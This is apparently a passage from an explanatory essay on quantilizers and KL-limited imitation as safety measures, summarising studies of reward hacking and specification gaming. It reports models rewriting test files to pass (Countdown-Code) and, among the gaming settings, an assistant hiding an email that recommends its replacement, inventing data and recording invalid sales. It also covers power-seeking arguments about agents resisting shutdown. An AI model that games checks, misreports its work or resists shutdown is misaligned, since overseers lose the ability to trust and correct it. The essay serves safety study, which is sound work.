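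If the extra description takes 30 bits, the second hypothesis has at least about a billionth of the weight of the first. An agent trained to maximise reward can wait for the alarm and then behave as the second hypothesis predicts. It pays for this once, with a total divergence of about 30 bits at most, and can pursue reward for the rest of its life. In general, the number of extra bits is

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history)),

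where K is the length of the shortest program that produces something, U is the utility function, E is an event that has never happened before, v is a value just below the best achievable, and ξ(history) is the probability that the imitator gave to everything so far. The constant d covers the code for the search. The demonstrators' caution doesn't appear in the formula, and neither does the amount of training data. More data helps only by using up the simple events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

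The theorem is a bigger problem for optimisation under a KL limit than for sampling. An agent that samples directly from the imitator would switch to reward-seeking only as often as the imitator predicts, and a quantilizer could raise that probability only by a capped factor, but an optimiser with a loose enough KL limit could switch every time. A real imitator might include many hypotheses that predict such a switch, though, and their probabilities would add up.

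### The silent teacher

No real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. One copy played a student, and the agent, which started from the same model, played a teacher. A separate classifier scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and the agent was rewarded according to that score. The agent's total KL divergence from the original model was capped at 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit).

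With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, earning half the maximum reward. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, because once the silence was established, the model gave further silence a high probability and continuing it added little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent adopted this behaviour only partly. When the conversations were longer, the 20-nat agent was silent in a larger share of its turns, although its divergence per token was lower.

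GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations and rated the original model better than the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time. Ten nats is enough to make a behaviour about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 comparable human conversations features a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they infer that the agent moved further from human behaviour than from the model of it. This inference rests on a reasonable guess about the training data. The agent was a bad teacher but did nothing catastrophic, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to test the theorem directly.

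One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of the imitator's leading hypotheses. If one hypothesis gives an ordinary route 70% and the lobby 30%, and another gives them 90% and 10%, the imitator gives them 70% and 10%. With the remaining 20% probability, it requests help from a person. When the true description of the demonstrators is among the leading hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators would. A limit on KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the demonstrators. Requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody knows a practical way to build such an imitator for a large language model.

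### What a draw contains after reinforcement learning

The case for sampling usually assumes a model of human behaviour, but developers now train most leading language models further by reinforcement learning. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that when this training includes a KL penalty, its ideal result is the starting distribution exponentially tilted by the reward, which acts as the score. An ordinary draw from the trained model therefore comes from a distribution that the score has already shaped.

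A quantilizer limits how often a behaviour occurs only relative to how common it is in the distribution the designer supplies. Suppose a way of cheating makes up 0.1% of a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning and 20% afterwards. A 10% quantilizer would cheat at most 1% of the time on the earlier model, but on the later one it could cheat every time without exceeding its limit.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of change in a small puzzle. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both its solution file and the test file. The reward depends on passing the test, so a model can earn it by rewriting the test to accept anything. The researchers first collected solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept only those that passed. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, so filtering by the test could not remove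 them.

They fine-tuned several smaller models on this set, then applied reinforcement learning. After this training, a version of Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96.3% of its answers when it always took the most probable next token. It still cheated in 85.0% when it sampled tokens at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Sampling had little effect because training had moved most of the probability to cheating. By comparison, a 10% quantilizer on the original demonstrations could cheat at most 12% of the time.

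Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated after the same treatment. Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. One of them, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, cheated about 60% of the time whether it sampled or took the most probable token. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports a subtler form of cheating in reasoning tasks, where models satisfy the automatic checker's assumptions without doing the reasoning it is supposed to check.

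### Specification gaming in larger models

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for similar behaviour in a wider range of tasks and models. Specification gaming means scoring well through an action that the developers or users did not intend. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The eight settings were:

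| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the rating link from an angry customer more often than from a friendly one |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Easy programming problems | Passing every test, including one that is wrong |
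| Hard programming problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, known scoring | Choosing a wrong answer that the grader will reward |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a harmful action that has a high reward |

Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Newer models have since replaced these, but *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also found cheating among 2026 models, most of which cheated more as the tasks became harder.

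To isolate the effect of training, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a 170% rise would take a rate from 10% to 27%. On average, the rate rose by 43% in non-programming settings and by 301% in programming settings. Much of the training had used programming problems, which may explain the difference.

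Part of the increase may be due to the later models being more capable, since the earlier ones sometimes made too little progress in the complicated settings to have a chance to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also could not tell whether the later models had learned to cheat during training or had picked up a general style of reasoning that leads to cheating. The risk to an operator who samples from the finished model is the same in both cases.

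Instructions helped but were not enough. When the prompt let models skip an impossible data-entry task, gaming in that setting fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. Telling models not to use the particular exploit lowered the rate for all but Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. But the operator has to know the exploit to forbid it, and an operator who knew it could have corrected the scoring instead.

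### Extreme means to a modest goal

Some of these models rewrote the test to get credit for solving a single number puzzle. The objection about the agent that wanted only a few trillion paperclips applies here too, because drastic action can be the surest way to achieve even a modest goal.

Suppose the courier has to deliver one parcel. Its best ordinary route succeeds 99% of the time. Disabling every other robot in the building, so that nothing blocks the lifts, raises this to 99.9%. An expected-utility maximiser that values only this delivery disables the robots for the extra 0.9 percentage points. Limiting the goal to a single parcel doesn't prevent this, since the agent can always do more to make success certain.

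As before, a quantilizer seldom picks such a plan if it is rare enough in the base distribution. MIRI gives the example of a system told to cure cancer. Lowering cancer rates by giving people some other fatal disease would be a bizarre plan by human standards, so a quantilizer would be less likely to choose it. This protection works only while the selection is mild, and requiring near-certain success can make it too strong. If the engineer conditions on a 99.5% chance of delivery, only the drastic plan qualifies, so the courier uses it every time.

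*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) makes a more formal version of the objection, extending an argument about maximisers to other rules, including quantilizers. Suppose an agent can end up in ten situations, and in only one does it let people switch it off. If its goal ranks the ten at random, a maximiser avoids being switched off 90% of the time, because the other nine require staying on. A 20% quantilizer that starts from a uniform distribution draws from the top two and also stays on 90% of the time.

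The uniform distribution already gives staying on a probability of 90%, so quantilizing has not made it more likely. If people in the agent's position would accept being switched off in 99.9% of cases, a 20% quantilizer on a faithful model of them would resist in at most 0.5% of cases. The objection is therefore strong against quantilizing random plans but much weaker against quantilizing human ones. For a model that reinforcement learning has changed, the answer depends on how often it resists being switched off.

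The SatisfIA researchers, who design agents that aim for a set level instead of a maximum, accept much of the objection. They doubt that unsafe plans are rare enough for a uniform draw to avoid them. They would instead use explicit safety criteria, such as how much power or control a plan gives the agent, to choose among the plans that meet the goal. One measure would be the number of situations the agent could reach, but this is usually too large to compute, so they are working on approximations. They also think a system should refuse tasks that would foreseeably conflict with other people's goals, and that for the most powerful systems a panel of people might have to approve each plan. A panel could reject the plan to disable the other robots if the robot disclosed it, but would have more trouble with a plan of 20 steps that are ordinary individually but dangerous in combination.
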